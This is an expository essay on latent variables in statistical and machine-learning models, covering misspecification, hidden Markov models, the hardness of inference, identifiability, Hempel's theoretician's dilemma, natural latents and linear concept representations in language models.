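The main criticism of latent variables is that a misspecified model can predict well even though its latent estimates are wrong. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, imagines a model that infers from people's purchases how much they value different drinks, but has no data on the temperature outside. Suppose a shop sells 100 drinks a day, half of all days are warm, and cold drinks make up 80% of sales on warm days and 20% on cool days. A model that explains purchases by a fixed preference plus chance will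 estimate that customers are indifferent between hot and cold drinks. It will correctly forecast the year's sales of each, but its forecast for a heatwave would be badly wrong, because customers strongly prefer cold drinks on warm days and hot drinks on cool days.

The model's standard error will also be too small. After 100 days and 10,000 sales, the model estimates that 50% of drinks sold in the long run will be cold, with a standard error of half a percentage point. It treats the sales as independent, but everyone who buys a drink on the same day experiences the same weather. With only 100 days of weather, the real standard error is about 3 points. If the shop had ten times as many customers, the model's standard error would fall to 0.16 points, while the real one would still be about 3.

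A quantity in a model may have no true value, as in Steinhardt's other example, a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. If the curve is y = x² and the data are spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than 0.17 over that range. Data spread evenly from x = 2 to x = 3 give a slope of 5. More data from either range would make that estimate more precise, but neither estimate is the slope of the curve, because the slope changes with x.

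The usual reply is that statisticians can test their models. Blei explains one such test, the *posterior predictive check*. A statistician draws values of the latent variables from the posterior, simulates a new data set from them, and repeats this many times. If the real data would be unusual among the simulated sets, something is wrong with the model. In the drinks example, nearly all simulated days would have between 35 and 65 cold drinks sold, while real days have about 80 or about 20. This mismatch suggests adding another latent variable for conditions on each day.

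Blei gives an example from Thomas Belin and Donald Rubin, who modelled how quickly people with and without schizophrenia responded in a psychological task. They compared real and simulated data on three measures: the largest and smallest variance in response times among the people with schizophrenia, and the average variance within each person. They built four increasingly complex models this way before choosing one to assess on future data.

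A check can find only the faults that its measure reveals. The drinks model would pass if the statistician looked only at total sales. If the shop had not recorded dates, no measure of its sales would reveal the effect of the weather. Posterior predictive checks are also lenient because they test a model on the same data used to fit it. Blei therefore describes a second method, holding back some of the data and seeing how well the model predicts it. But neither method tests the latent variable directly, and models with different latent variables can make the same predictions.

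Steinhardt proposes trusting a latent estimate only if it predicts well in a wide range of situations, including ones where somebody has intervened. The drinks model would fail this test in the first heatwave. He concedes that it is less clear how to train a model for situations nobody has observed. One reader of the essay objected that a sufficiently capable learner wouldn't keep fitting a straight line to an obvious parabola, because it would consider other curves. This is a good answer to the line example, but a learner with undated sales records could not recover the weather by trying more models.

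It helps if someone can observe the latent variable in at least some cases. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) studied models that use cheap, unreliable sources to infer the correct labels for data, and asked whether a few correctly labelled examples are better than many unlabelled ones. They proved that using only unlabelled data adds a bias when the model is misspecified, and devised a correction that removes this bias in certain cases.

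## What latent variables save in computation, and what they cost

A latent variable can reduce the computation needed for a forecast, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A model with the right hidden quantity may need far fewer numbers and far less arithmetic than one that relates the observables directly to each other. But the forecaster then has to infer the hidden quantity, which is sometimes the hardest part of the problem.

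### A million numbers or 41

Suppose a clinic gives each patient twenty tests, each of which comes out positive or negative. There are 2²⁰ possible sets of results, and a table of their probabilities contains 1,048,575 numbers, since the last one follows from the others. If the results are independent once we know whether the patient has a certain disease, 41 numbers are enough. One is the share of patients with the disease. The other forty give, for each test, the chance of a positive result in people who have the disease and in people who don't. With z for the disease, the probability of any set of results is

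p(x₁, …, x₂₀) = Σ p(z) · p(x₁ | z) · … · p(x₂₀ | z)

where the sum has two terms, one for each value of z. A latent variable with ten possible values would take 209 numbers.

*Structured Probabilistic Models for Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, notes that a full table requires memory, time to compute with it or draw samples from it, and data to fill it in. Records of 1,000 patients would leave more than 99.9% of the clinic's table empty, but they could give reasonable estimates of the 41 numbers, as long as the disease is not too rare.

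The small model is small because it rules out some possibilities. For example, it can't describe two tests that tend to go wrong together because the laboratory runs them on the same blood sample. If that happens often, the model will be overconfident for the same reason as the drinks model.

Some savings of this kind need no latent variable. The *Deep Learning* chapter describes a relay race in which Alice hands over to Bob and Bob to Carol. All three finishing times are observable, and each is rounded to one of 100 values. A full table of their joint probabilities needs 999,999 numbers. But Alice's time affects Carol's only through Bob's, so it is enough to store the probabilities of Alice's times, of Bob's given Alice's, and of Carol's given Bob's, which takes 19,899 numbers.

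This works because each runner's time depends directly on at most one other runner's time. In the clinic, by contrast, every test result is evidence about all the others. Without the disease in the model, the forecast for the twentieth test depends on all nineteen before it, and a table for that test alone has 2¹⁹ (524,288) entries. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the general method of choosing a simple distribution for each value of the latent variable, then marginalising to get a complicated one.

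The same saving in computation may be a reason why people sort the world into kinds. Someone who sees feathers on an unfamiliar animal also expects a beak, eggs and light bones. Twenty such traits form 190 pairs, so it is easier to connect each trait to the single idea of a bird than to keep track of how every pair is related. A new observation then changes the probability of "bird", which changes the probabilities of the other traits but leaves most of the person's other beliefs as they were. This is a reason to expect latent variables in any reasoner with limited memory and time, though it doesn't show that a particular reasoner has them.

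### Following a hidden state

In a hidden Markov model, the latent variable can change at every step. If there are K possible states and T observations, the hidden states could have followed Kᵀ different paths, and the probability of the observations is a sum over all of them. With two states and 100 observations, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ paths, too many to sum one by one.

The *forward algorithm* gets the same answer without listing the paths. Jurafsky and Martin explain it with a puzzle by Jason Eisner, in which a climatologist of the year 2799 infers which days were hot from a diary of how many ice creams somebody ate. The future depends on the past only through the current state. Two paths that have reached the same state therefore have the same prospects, and the algorithm can add their probabilities together and forget how they differed. Let αₜ(j) be the probability of seeing the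 first t observations and being in state j at time t. Then

αₜ(j) = p(xₜ | j) · Σ αₜ₋₁(i) · p(j | i)

where the sum runs over the states i that could have come before. At each step there are K values to compute, and each is a sum of K terms, so the whole calculation takes about TK² steps. For two states and 100 observations, this is about 400.

Dividing the α values by their total gives the *belief state*, the probability distribution over the current hidden state given the observations so far. The forecaster needs to remember only this distribution, however long the sequence becomes.

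A dealer has two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.1. The dealer is equally likely to start with either, and after each flip secretly swaps coins with probability 0.1. The first flip is heads with probability 0.5. If it lands heads, the probability that the dealer used coin A rises to 0.9. The dealer may then have swapped, so the probability that the next flip uses coin A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability that it lands heads is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. The table continues the calculation for a second head and then a tail.

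| Flip just seen | Probability it was coin A | Probability of coin A next | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Heads | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.756 |
| Heads | 0.976 | 0.881 | 0.805 |
| Tails | 0.451 | 0.461 | 0.469 |

However many heads come up in a row, the forecast never rises above 0.811, because there is always a chance that the dealer has just swapped. The order of the flips also matters. Heads, heads, tails leads to a forecast of 0.469, while tails, heads, heads leads to 0.781. For a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, both sequences would lead to the same forecast. The belief state is a sufficient statistic for the dealer's flips, but the counts of heads and tails are not, because they leave out the order.

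A forecaster who remembered only the last few flips would do almost as well, though never exactly as well. After three heads in a row, the forecast is 0.811 if the flip before them was a head and 0.808 if it was a tail. The model needs only five numbers (one for the starting coin, two for the swaps and two for the coins' biases), while a table of probabilities for all sequences of twenty flips would again need 1,048,575.

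### Noisy copies of a hidden bit

In *The Free Transformer*, Fleuret (2025) argues that predicting without the latent variable can be needlessly complicated, and he uses a small example to motivate language models that draw latent variables explicitly. A fair coin flip sets a hidden bit Z to 0 or 1. Each observation is a copy of Z, but is wrong with probability ε (epsilon). The rule for predicting the next observation is simple if Z is known. It is 1 with probability 1 − ε if Z is 1, and with probability ε if Z is 0.

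Now take a forecaster who doesn't know Z and has seen k ones and m zeros. That record has probability (1 − ε)ᵏεᵐ if Z is 1, and εᵏ(1 − ε)ᵐ if Z is 0. Another one would multiply these by 1 − ε and ε respectively. The two values of Z were equally likely at the start, so the forecast is the new total divided by the old:

P(next is 1) = [(1 − ε)ᵏ⁺¹εᵐ + εᵏ⁺¹(1 − ε)ᵐ] / [(1 − ε)ᵏεᵐ + εᵏ(1 − ε)ᵐ]

With ε = 0.1, two ones in a row give (0.729 + 0.001)/(0.81 + 0.01), so the third observation is 1 with probability 0.890. (The formulas in Fleuret's paper have the outcomes the other way round and give the probability of a zero.)

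The second rule is certainly longer, but it isn't much more work. Dividing top and bottom by (1 − ε)ᵏεᵐ shows that the forecast depends only on d, the number of ones minus the number of zeros:

P(next is 1) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + (ε/(1 − ε))ᵈ)

A program could keep one running total, d, adding 1 for each one and subtracting 1 for each zero, and compute the forecast from d with a fixed function. With ε = 0.1, the forecast is 0.5 when d is 0, 0.82 when d is 1 and 0.89 when d is 2.

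Fleuret says worse examples are easy to find, particularly when the hidden quantity is a position in the sequence. He describes strings of 64 characters that are blank except for one letter repeated eight times, starting at a random place. Knowing the starting place would make every character predictable, but a forecaster who doesn't know it has to keep revising the chance that the letters are about to begin. If all 57 possible starting places are equally likely, that chance rises from 1/57 at the first character to 1/2 after 55 blanks. Fleuret also replaces a sixteenth of the characters with exclamation marks, any of which might hide the first letter. A trained network will estimate these probabilities with some error, and he thinks the errors cause trouble.

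His argument is strongest for programs that generate text. A program that writes film reviews can set at the start whether the next one will be favourable, so it has the value of Z without having to infer it. A program that predicts the text of somebody else's review must infer the reviewer's opinion from the words so far, whether or not its designers included a variable for that opinion.

### Sums without a shortcut

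The dealer needed only a few multiplications per flip to infer the latent variable, but inference in other models can take much more computation. A *belief network*, also called a Bayesian network, is a diagram of variables in which arrows show which ones depend directly on which. Inference is quick if the arrows form a tree, but it can become very slow if several hidden causes share an effect. For example, thirty diseases might be unrelated in the general population, but in a patient with a fever, evidence for flu makes malaria less likely. The forecaster therefore can't consider the diseases separately, and there are more than a billion combinations of them.

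A clever method may make exact inference fast in particular belief networks, but no known method is fast for all of them. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* cites Cooper's proof that exact inference in arbitrary networks is *NP-hard*. A fast method for it would therefore also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

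The *Deep Learning* chapter sketches a construction that shows why. It starts with a logic puzzle made up of clauses such as "A or not B or C", where a fair coin sets each letter to true or false. A hidden variable for each clause records whether the clause holds. Further variables combine these in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single variable records whether every clause holds. The probability that this last variable is true is the fraction of all settings that solve the puzzle. Calculating it exactly amounts to counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. The network takes very little memory to store, since each variable depends on only a few others. A latent-variable model can therefore save a lot of storage and still be impractical to use.

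According to the chapter, this example is contrived, but NP-hard networks are common in practice. The usual response is to approximate. In *variational inference*, for instance, a program searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the true posterior.

Radar tracking involves another sum of this kind. Suppose ten aircraft produce ten blips and nobody knows which blip came from which aircraft. The pairing is a latent variable with 3,628,800 possible values. To get the probability of the blips, we multiply ten likelihoods for each pairing and add the products. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the *permanent* of the table of likelihoods. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November 2026 that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. ("Polynomial"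 here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table.) The smallest known circuits roughly double in size with each added row. Fast randomised methods can still approximate the permanent of a table with no negative entries, and likelihoods are never negative.

### Easy to write, hard to predict

Inference can be hard even when the process behind a text is simple. Suppose a program picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them, and prints the product followed by the two primes. With small primes, it might print "8633 = 89 × 97". The program only has to multiply, but a predictor that has read "8633 =" has to factorise the number to know what comes next. No published method can factorise the product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes in practice.

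Multiplying primes is a candidate for a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The primes are a latent variable until the program prints them. Once the product has appeared, the posterior puts all its weight on a single pair of primes, so no mathematical uncertainty remains. Bayes' rule defines the right forecast but doesn't give a feasible way to calculate it. Printing the primes first would remove the difficulty, because a predictor could then multiply them.

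*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves theorems about language models based on this kind of example. The theorems cover autoregressive models, including ordinary transformers, whose number of parameters and time to compute each next-symbol probability grow at most polynomially with the length of the text. They hold however long the models are trained, and even if an oracle supplies the parameters.

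Their main construction is a language in which each string is a logic puzzle followed by a solution. One string begins with "(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)" and ends with 1101, the values of the four letters. Predicting the first digit of the solution is hard, even though checking a complete string is easy. To find out whether some puzzle φ has a solution, we can add a new first letter A₀ and form the puzzle "not A₀, or φ". This puzzle always has solutions in which A₀ is 0, but it has solutions in which A₀ is 1 exactly when φ can be solved. If a model gave the correct probability that the first digit, the value of A₀, is 1, we could therefore tell whether φ has a solution by checking whether that probability was above zero.

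So no compact autoregressive model has exactly the right probabilities for this language, or even gives positive probability to all the valid strings and no others. Lin and colleagues also construct a language for which no compact model can approximate the next-symbol probabilities to within any constant factor, even if the model can use randomness. Roth had already shown in 1996 that approximate inference in belief networks is NP-hard.

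Another of their theorems implies that a compact autoregressive model must give some contradiction at least as high a probability as some logical truth. This is less damaging than it sounds, because any model that gives every string a positive probability, as language models normally do, has this fault for a simpler reason. There are infinitely many logical truths, so the probabilities of the long ones must shrink towards zero, and some will fall below that of a short contradiction.

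Latent variables get round the main limitation, at a price. A program could secretly choose values for the letters and then write a puzzle that they solve, making sure that each clause is true. It would write only solvable puzzles, and each step would be easy. But to find the probability that it writes a given puzzle, one would have to add up contributions from every setting that solves it. Lin and colleagues prove that autoregressive models with latent variables can produce languages that no compact model without them can match, and that these models lose the ability to score a given text quickly. They compare four families of models:

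| Family | Compact | Quick to score a text | Quick to generate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes, up to a constant | No |
| Autoregressive with latent variables | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes |

An energy-based model gives a score to each complete text, and turning the scores into probabilities requires summing them over all possible texts. Some latent-variable models are restricted to keep scoring fast, but then the limitation on autoregressive models applies to them too. Lin and colleagues cite two studies in which these restricted models predicted worse than unrestricted ones.

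A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is using latent variables, if we count only the answer as the observable. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites results showing that enough intermediate steps extend what transformers can compute. But under the assumption behind the theorems, no model that writes a polynomial number of steps could solve every puzzle put in its prompt.

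That assumption, written NP ⊄ P/poly, is that the hardest problems with easily checked solutions stay hard even with a polynomial-size set of precomputed hints for each input length. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either. The result on the permanent concerns an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that theorists had long regarded as an easier first step toward it. I expect few specialists doubt the assumption, but the theorems have a more practical limit.

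These results concern the worst case as texts grow without bound, and they don't show how often a hard prediction comes up in ordinary writing. Lin and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the practical loss is small. They multiplied the probability that a trained autoregressive model gave each complete text by a learned correction, which frees the model from the restriction of predicting one symbol at a time. Predictions improved only slightly on encyclopedia articles, Yelp reviews and news. The correction was hard to train, though, so the true gap could be larger.

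### Counting heads without a bias

A sceptic could accept the savings described above but deny that they are a reason to use latent variables. The savings come from conditional independence, which a predictor can exploit without representing the hidden quantity. Laplace's rule does this with two counters, and predicting the noisy copies takes only one.

The dealer looks like a better case for latent variables, because counting heads doesn't work there. But the forecast f is always 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability of coin A, so anyone who knows the forecast can recover the belief state. Substituting one for the other gives a rule that updates the forecast directly:

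after heads, f becomes 0.9 − 0.072/f

after tails, f becomes 0.1 + 0.072/(1 − f)

Starting from 0.5, two heads and then a tail give 0.756, 0.805 and 0.469, as before. A program with this rule stores one number and has no variable for which coin the dealer is holding.

So the sceptic is right about the computation needed to run a predictor. The latent variable still helps people find the rule, since few would arrive at 0.072 without thinking about two coins and a dealer. It also makes the rule easier to change. If the dealer swapped with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the hidden Markov model would need one new number, while both constants in the shortcut would change, giving 0.8 − 0.054/f after heads. And if somebody glimpsed the coin in the dealer's hand, the model could set the probability of that coin to 1, whereas the shortcut has no rule for using such evidence.

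A latent variable does not guarantee that prediction takes little computation. The two primes are a simple hidden cause, but they are no help to someone who has seen only their product. Prediction takes little computation when the past has a summary that is small and quick to update. Looking for a hidden cause is often a good way to find such a summary, and a belief state is one whenever the number of hidden states is manageable.

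With two coins, the current forecast contains all the information in the belief state. If the dealer had three coins of different biases, the belief state would generally consist of two independent numbers, and two histories could lead to the same forecast for the next flip but different forecasts for the flip after it. A program that predicted as well as possible would therefore have to store more than its next forecast. It could usually store the probability that the next flip is heads and the probability that the next two both are, instead of probabilities for the three coins.

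## Different latent variables that make the same predictions

Someone who saw only the forecasts for the dealer's three coins could not tell which set of numbers a program was storing. Statisticians call this a problem of *identifiability*. A latent quantity is identifiable if different values of it always give the observables different probabilities, so that unlimited data would be enough to find the right value. If two values give every possible observation the same probability, no amount of data can distinguish them.

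Suppose Alice and Bob forecast the rolls of a die. Alice thinks the die has an unknown bias, meaning six unknown probabilities, and starts with a uniform prior over them. Bob doesn't use a bias. He gives any particular sequence of n rolls the probability

5! · n₁! · … · n₆! / (n + 5)!

where n₁ to n₆ count how often each face came up. Both of them give two sixes in a row a probability of 1/21, compared with 1/36 for a die known to be fair. Alice's explanation is that the first six is evidence of a bias towards sixes. For Bob, the rolls are simply correlated. The two agree on every other sequence as well, so no run of rolls could settle which description is right.

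Sometimes two models differ only in the names of their latent variables. If we swap the names of the dealer's two coins, A and B, and also swap the biases listed under those names, every forecast stays the same. The topics in a ten-topic model can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which fit the articles equally well. Statisticians usually ignore this ambiguity and call such a model identifiable "up to relabelling".

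Other ambiguities matter more, because two models can agree on everything anyone has observed and still disagree about something new. Suppose somebody repeatedly takes a coin from a large bag, flips it three times and puts it back. In one bag, half the coins have a bias of 0.9 and half have a bias of 0.1. In another, 32% of the coins have two heads, 32% have two tails and 36% are fair. The probability of three heads is 0.365 for both bags, and the other seven outcomes also have the same probabilities for both. Even after a million coins, we could not tell which bag we had. A fourth flip of each coin would help, because after three heads the probability of another head is 0.899 for the first bag and 0.938 for the second.

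### A code that means nothing

Neural networks have the same problem. A *variational autoencoder* is a network that represents each item, such as a photograph, by a short list of numbers called a code. Its encoder estimates the code from the item, and its decoder turns a code into a probability distribution over items. The code is a latent variable, and marginalising over it gives the probability of an item. Training adjusts the network to make the training photographs more probable, but does not require the code to stand for anything in them.

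Suppose the code has two numbers, and in one trained network the first follows the width of a face and the second the person's age. An engineer could rotate every code by 45 degrees and add a step to the decoder that rotates it back. The prior on codes is usually a normal distribution that rotation doesn't change, so the altered network gives each photograph exactly the same probability as before, even though each number in the code now mixes width and age.

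The code can even carry no information. A decoder for coin flips could apply Laplace's rule to the flips so far and ignore the code. Its forecasts would be ideal, while the code would be random noise. Training can encourage this, because the usual objective penalizes the information that the encoder puts into the code, and a decoder that predicts just as well without the code avoids the penalty. Engineers call this failure *posterior collapse*.

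### The theoretician's dilemma

Everitt's textbook treats latent variables as commonplace, but he doubted that they were anything beyond the data. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) reprints a passage in which he describes "verbal ability" as shorthand for the correlations between certain test scores. He still thought the concept could be extremely helpful.

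In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), the philosopher Carl Hempel asks whether science needs unobservables. He starts with the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. This rule has exceptions, since some wood sinks and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. To keep the example simple, Hempel treats specific gravity as unobservable. But specific gravity is weight divided by volume, and we can measure both, so we could state the law in terms of weight and volume without mentioning specific gravity.

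The dilemma extends this to every theory:

1. The unobservable terms of a theory have the purpose of connecting observables, so that we can get from what we have seen to what we will see.
2. If the terms don't serve this purpose, they are unnecessary.
3. If they do serve it, laws that mention only observables could make the same connections, so the terms are again unnecessary.
4. Any theory's terms either serve the purpose or don't, so they are unnecessary in every theory.

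Most of the dispute is about the third step, which Hempel traces to the psychologists Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner. Skinner argued that if a stimulus determines some hidden state of an animal, and that state determines its response, then the stimulus determines the response, so a psychologist might as well study that connection directly. Laplace's rule, for example, goes straight from the counts of heads and tails to the forecast.

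Specific gravity was easy to remove because it can be defined in terms of observables. Most theoretical terms cannot, but in 1953 the logician William Craig published a theorem that covers them too. It shows that for any theory in formal logic that meets some easily met conditions, a second theory can be constructed that uses only observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences.

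The first step is to keep every consequence of the original theory that mentions only observables, and throw the rest away. This preserves every deduction from one observation to another, because if the theory lets us deduce observation O₂ from observation O₁, then "if O₁ then O₂" is one of the consequences we kept.

This leaves an infinite collection of sentences. To count as a proper theory, it needs axioms that we can recognise by a mechanical test. Ketland, in *Craig's Theorem*, states that if a machine could list all of a theory's theorems, the theory has axioms that a machine could recognise. To construct these axioms, we write the first sentence on the list once, the second twice with "and" in between, the third three times, and so on. The repetition doesn't change what each sentence means. To check whether a sentence is an axiom, we count its repetitions. If there are fifty, we run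 the list only as far as the fiftieth entry and compare that entry with the repeated sentence.

### Is the replacement good enough?

Craig's version of a theory is impractical. It always has infinitely many axioms, even when a few would do, and Craig said that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". The machine that lists them also has to work through the original theory, including its unobservables. Edward Tolman and Kenneth Spence, two other psychologists whom Hempel cites, similarly argued that Skinner's direct connections may be too complicated for anyone to find without breaking them into steps.

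These objections are practical. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) gives the natural reply that science could be impossibly complicated without theoretical terms, even if those terms added no information beyond the observable facts.

Hempel's own objection is that Craig's method preserves only deductions, while scientists also rely on evidence that falls short of proof. In his example theory, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, burns the skin, and ignites at 30 °C. A chemist finds a substance with the first five properties, concludes that it is probably white phosphorus, and predicts that it will catch fire in air warmer than 30 °C. The theory doesn't imply this, because something else might have the same five properties. The theory's only observational consequences are logical truths, so Craig's replacement is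 empty and gives the chemist no reason to expect a fire.

This is a strong objection to Craig's method but not to the third step in general, because probability theory can supply the forecasts that Craig's method loses. Suppose 1 sample in 100 is white phosphorus, and any other substance has each of the five properties with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. Then a sample with all five is white phosphorus with probability 0.999, and will catch fire with at least that probability. This last forecast involves only observables. Marginalising over a latent variable removes it from a statistical model, much as Craig's method removes theoretical terms from a theory in logic, but keeps the forecasts that are merely probable. The result can be as short as Laplace's rule or as long as the clinic's table of a million numbers.

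A third reply is that the replacement leaves out what the terms refer to. Scientists who talk about electric currents mean something that exists independently of the readings on their instruments, and they expect to discover new ways of detecting it. Hempel points out that if physicists had defined temperature as the reading on a mercury thermometer, they would have needed a new definition for temperatures at which mercury freezes or boils. He doesn't consider this decisive, since changing a definition is not a logical error. But he thinks that treating temperature as a real quantity, of which the thermometer reading is only one symptom, helps scientists find further connections. The example of the dealer's coins showed the same advantage, because a model with a variable for the coin could use a glimpse of the dealer's hand.

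Frank Ramsey had suggested another way to remove theoretical names. In the phosphorus example, his version would be that there are two properties such that anything with the first has the five symptoms, anything with the second catches fire above 30 °C, and anything with the first also has the second. This has the same observational consequences as the original without mentioning phosphorus. But as Hempel points out, it is still a claim that the hidden properties exist.

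The dilemma is therefore sound if the only purpose of a theory is to predict a fixed set of observables, and unsound if scientists also want it to guide them to new ones. (Hempel later came to see the picture of theories behind the essay as misleading, as he said in lectures from around 1970 that Lutz quotes in *On Hempel on Hempel*.) Either way, the dilemma is about what a predictor needs. A predictor could contain a latent variable it doesn't need, so we can't use the dilemma to work out what is inside one.

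### When two predictors must share a latent variable

Sometimes, agreement about observables does restrict the latent variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two forecasters, again called Alice and Bob, who give the same joint probabilities to two observables X₁ and X₂. Each observable can be a large batch of data, such as half of a long series of rolls. Alice's latent variable Λ (lambda) is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

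- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each observable determines Λ by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent variable Bob uses determines Alice's, as long as it also meets the mediation condition. Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, yet f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always match. Independent quantities can always match only if they are constant, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must be constant given Bob's variable, which means that it determines Λ. If Bob's variable is natural too, Alice's also determines his, and the two are the same apart from their labels.

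For example, suppose somebody secretly picks a pack of cards with red backs or a pack with blue backs, draws a card, puts it back, shuffles, and draws again from the same pack. The colour of the pack is a natural latent because either card reveals it, and once we know it, the first card gives no further information about the second. Bob might instead use the pack's serial number or the factory that made it. Any variable he uses has to explain why the two backs always match, so it has to determine the colour.

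The bias of a coin flipped twice fails the test because, although it meets the mediation condition, a single flip doesn't determine it. With a uniform prior over the bias, Alice gives two heads a probability of 1/3. Bob could get the same forecasts by treating the first flip as fair and supposing that the second matches it with probability 2/3. His latent variable is then the first flip, which trivially meets the mediation condition but doesn't determine the bias. Wentworth and Lorell use the same construction to show that only natural latents have the guarantee. Bob can always choose X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so the guarantee holds only if Alice's is a function of each.

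In most real cases the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was in the majority in each. With a uniform prior, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 0.918 bits if each batch were a single flip. For the batches of 1,000, the theorem guarantees that any latent variable that makes the two batches independent also determines Carol's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

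*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the idea to neural networks. In its example, Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob uses a large network that makes the same predictions. If a researcher finds activations in the network that make the first 100 numbers independent of the next 100, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias. Something similar should hold for text. A reader can tell what language a long article is in from either half, so any variable that accounts for all the connections between the halves must determine the language.

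But the guarantee only covers what information is present, which could be stored in any form. A plain recording of Carol's first 1,000 flips also makes the two batches independent, and anyone could calculate the majority from it. The same is true of Laplace's two counters. The theorem applies to both, so it can't show that a predictor has worked out the bias or contains anything more compact than the data. Wentworth and Lorell do expect predictors with limited capacity to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that meets the mediation condition. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, without proof.

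### A theorem about next-token prediction

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue in *I Predict Therefore I Am* that learning to predict the next token leads a language model to represent, in a simple form, the probabilities of hidden concepts.

They assume that a set of concepts c, such as the topic and language of a text, generates both the context x and the next token y. Given the concepts, the context and the next token are independent:

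p(x, y) = Σ p(c) · p(x | c) · p(y | c)

They also assume that the network has learned the true probabilities of the next token. A transformer ends its calculation with a vector f(x) for the context, and it scores each possible token by combining f(x) with a fixed vector for that token. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in f(x). Liu and colleagues write the same ratio in terms of the posterior on the concepts. They do this for enough pairs of tokens to solve for f(x), and get

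f(x) = A · [log p(c | x)] + b + remainder

The bracket lists the log posterior probabilities of every possible combination of concepts. A and b are the same for all contexts. If the remainder is negligible, the network's final vector is a linear function of the log posterior. That would help explain why researchers can often detect a concept in a language model with a weighted sum of its activations.

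Solving for f(x) requires tokens whose vectors point in sufficiently different directions. This *diversity condition* is mild, and a network with randomly initialised parameters almost certainly meets it. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy.

One problem is the assumption that the context and the next token are independent given the concepts. After "New", "York" is likely partly because of the word "New" itself, and a character's surname is likely to reappear because it appeared before. The concepts would have to include such details to make the context and the next token independent, and then they would no longer be the broad, human-interpretable concepts that the theorem is meant to be about.

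Making the remainder small requires three more conditions. The first is that the context and next token together almost completely reveal the concepts, which is reasonable for the language of a long article but not for an author's unstated intentions. Liu and colleagues mention intent and tone as concepts that a text may not reveal. The other two require the tokens used to solve for f(x) to all be nearly equivalent as evidence about the concepts, both on their own (the *TV condition*) and after any given context (the *coverage condition*). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the TV condition is hard to verify in practice.

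The coverage condition causes a more basic difficulty. Suppose "the" and "le" are two of the tokens used to solve for f(x). They are not equivalent as evidence about whether a text is in English or French. If they were, then by Bayes' rule no combination of concepts, and no context, would favour one over the other. The same would be true of the other tokens, so f(x) would be almost the same for every context. Relaxing the condition allows the context to matter, but the permitted remainder grows with the effect of the context. The theorem also has an exact version, for texts whose context and next token reveal the concepts with certainty. In that version, the remainder involves the logarithm of zero unless the next token reveals all the concepts by itself. The equation with the remainder included is useful algebra, but the theorem doesn't establish that the remainder is small for real text.

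Even without a remainder, f(x) might not determine the posterior. Forty yes-or-no concepts have about 1.1 trillion combinations, but a language model's final vector typically has only thousands of numbers, so many different posteriors would have to share the same vector. The result also applies only to the last layer, but Liu and colleagues note that other researchers have often found concepts represented most clearly in the middle layers.

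The experiments give the theory some indirect support. As the theory predicts, in simulations with known concepts, a linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables increased. Liu and colleagues also tested real language models, using 27 pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. For each pair, they compared the difference between the two inputs' vectors with the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell the inputs apart. In the Llama 2 and Pythia models, the weights for each concept lined up only with that concept's difference. The language model result is weak evidence, because a classifier trained on a pair will tend to line up with the difference between its members whatever the reason for that difference.

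### What can we learn from forecasts alone?

Forecasts can rule out latent variables. For example, the forecaster who squared the terms in Laplace's rule made forecasts that no prior on the coin's bias could produce. Forecasts in new situations can also distinguish models that agreed before, as forecasts of a fourth flip distinguish the two bags of coins.

It is much harder to show from forecasts that a predictor contains a particular latent variable. Ideal forecasts do show that the predictor distinguishes between any two histories that require different forecasts. So if a program makes ideal forecasts for the two-coin dealer while reading each flip only once, its memory must contain enough information to calculate the belief state. But the program may never calculate it, and its memory may store the information in a form that looks nothing like a probability for each coin.

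We can infer even less about a transformer, because it can look back at earlier tokens whenever it makes a prediction. The information those tokens contain about the text's hidden cause is therefore always available to it. To find out whether the network extracts and uses that information, researchers have to examine its activations and test how changing them affects its predictions.

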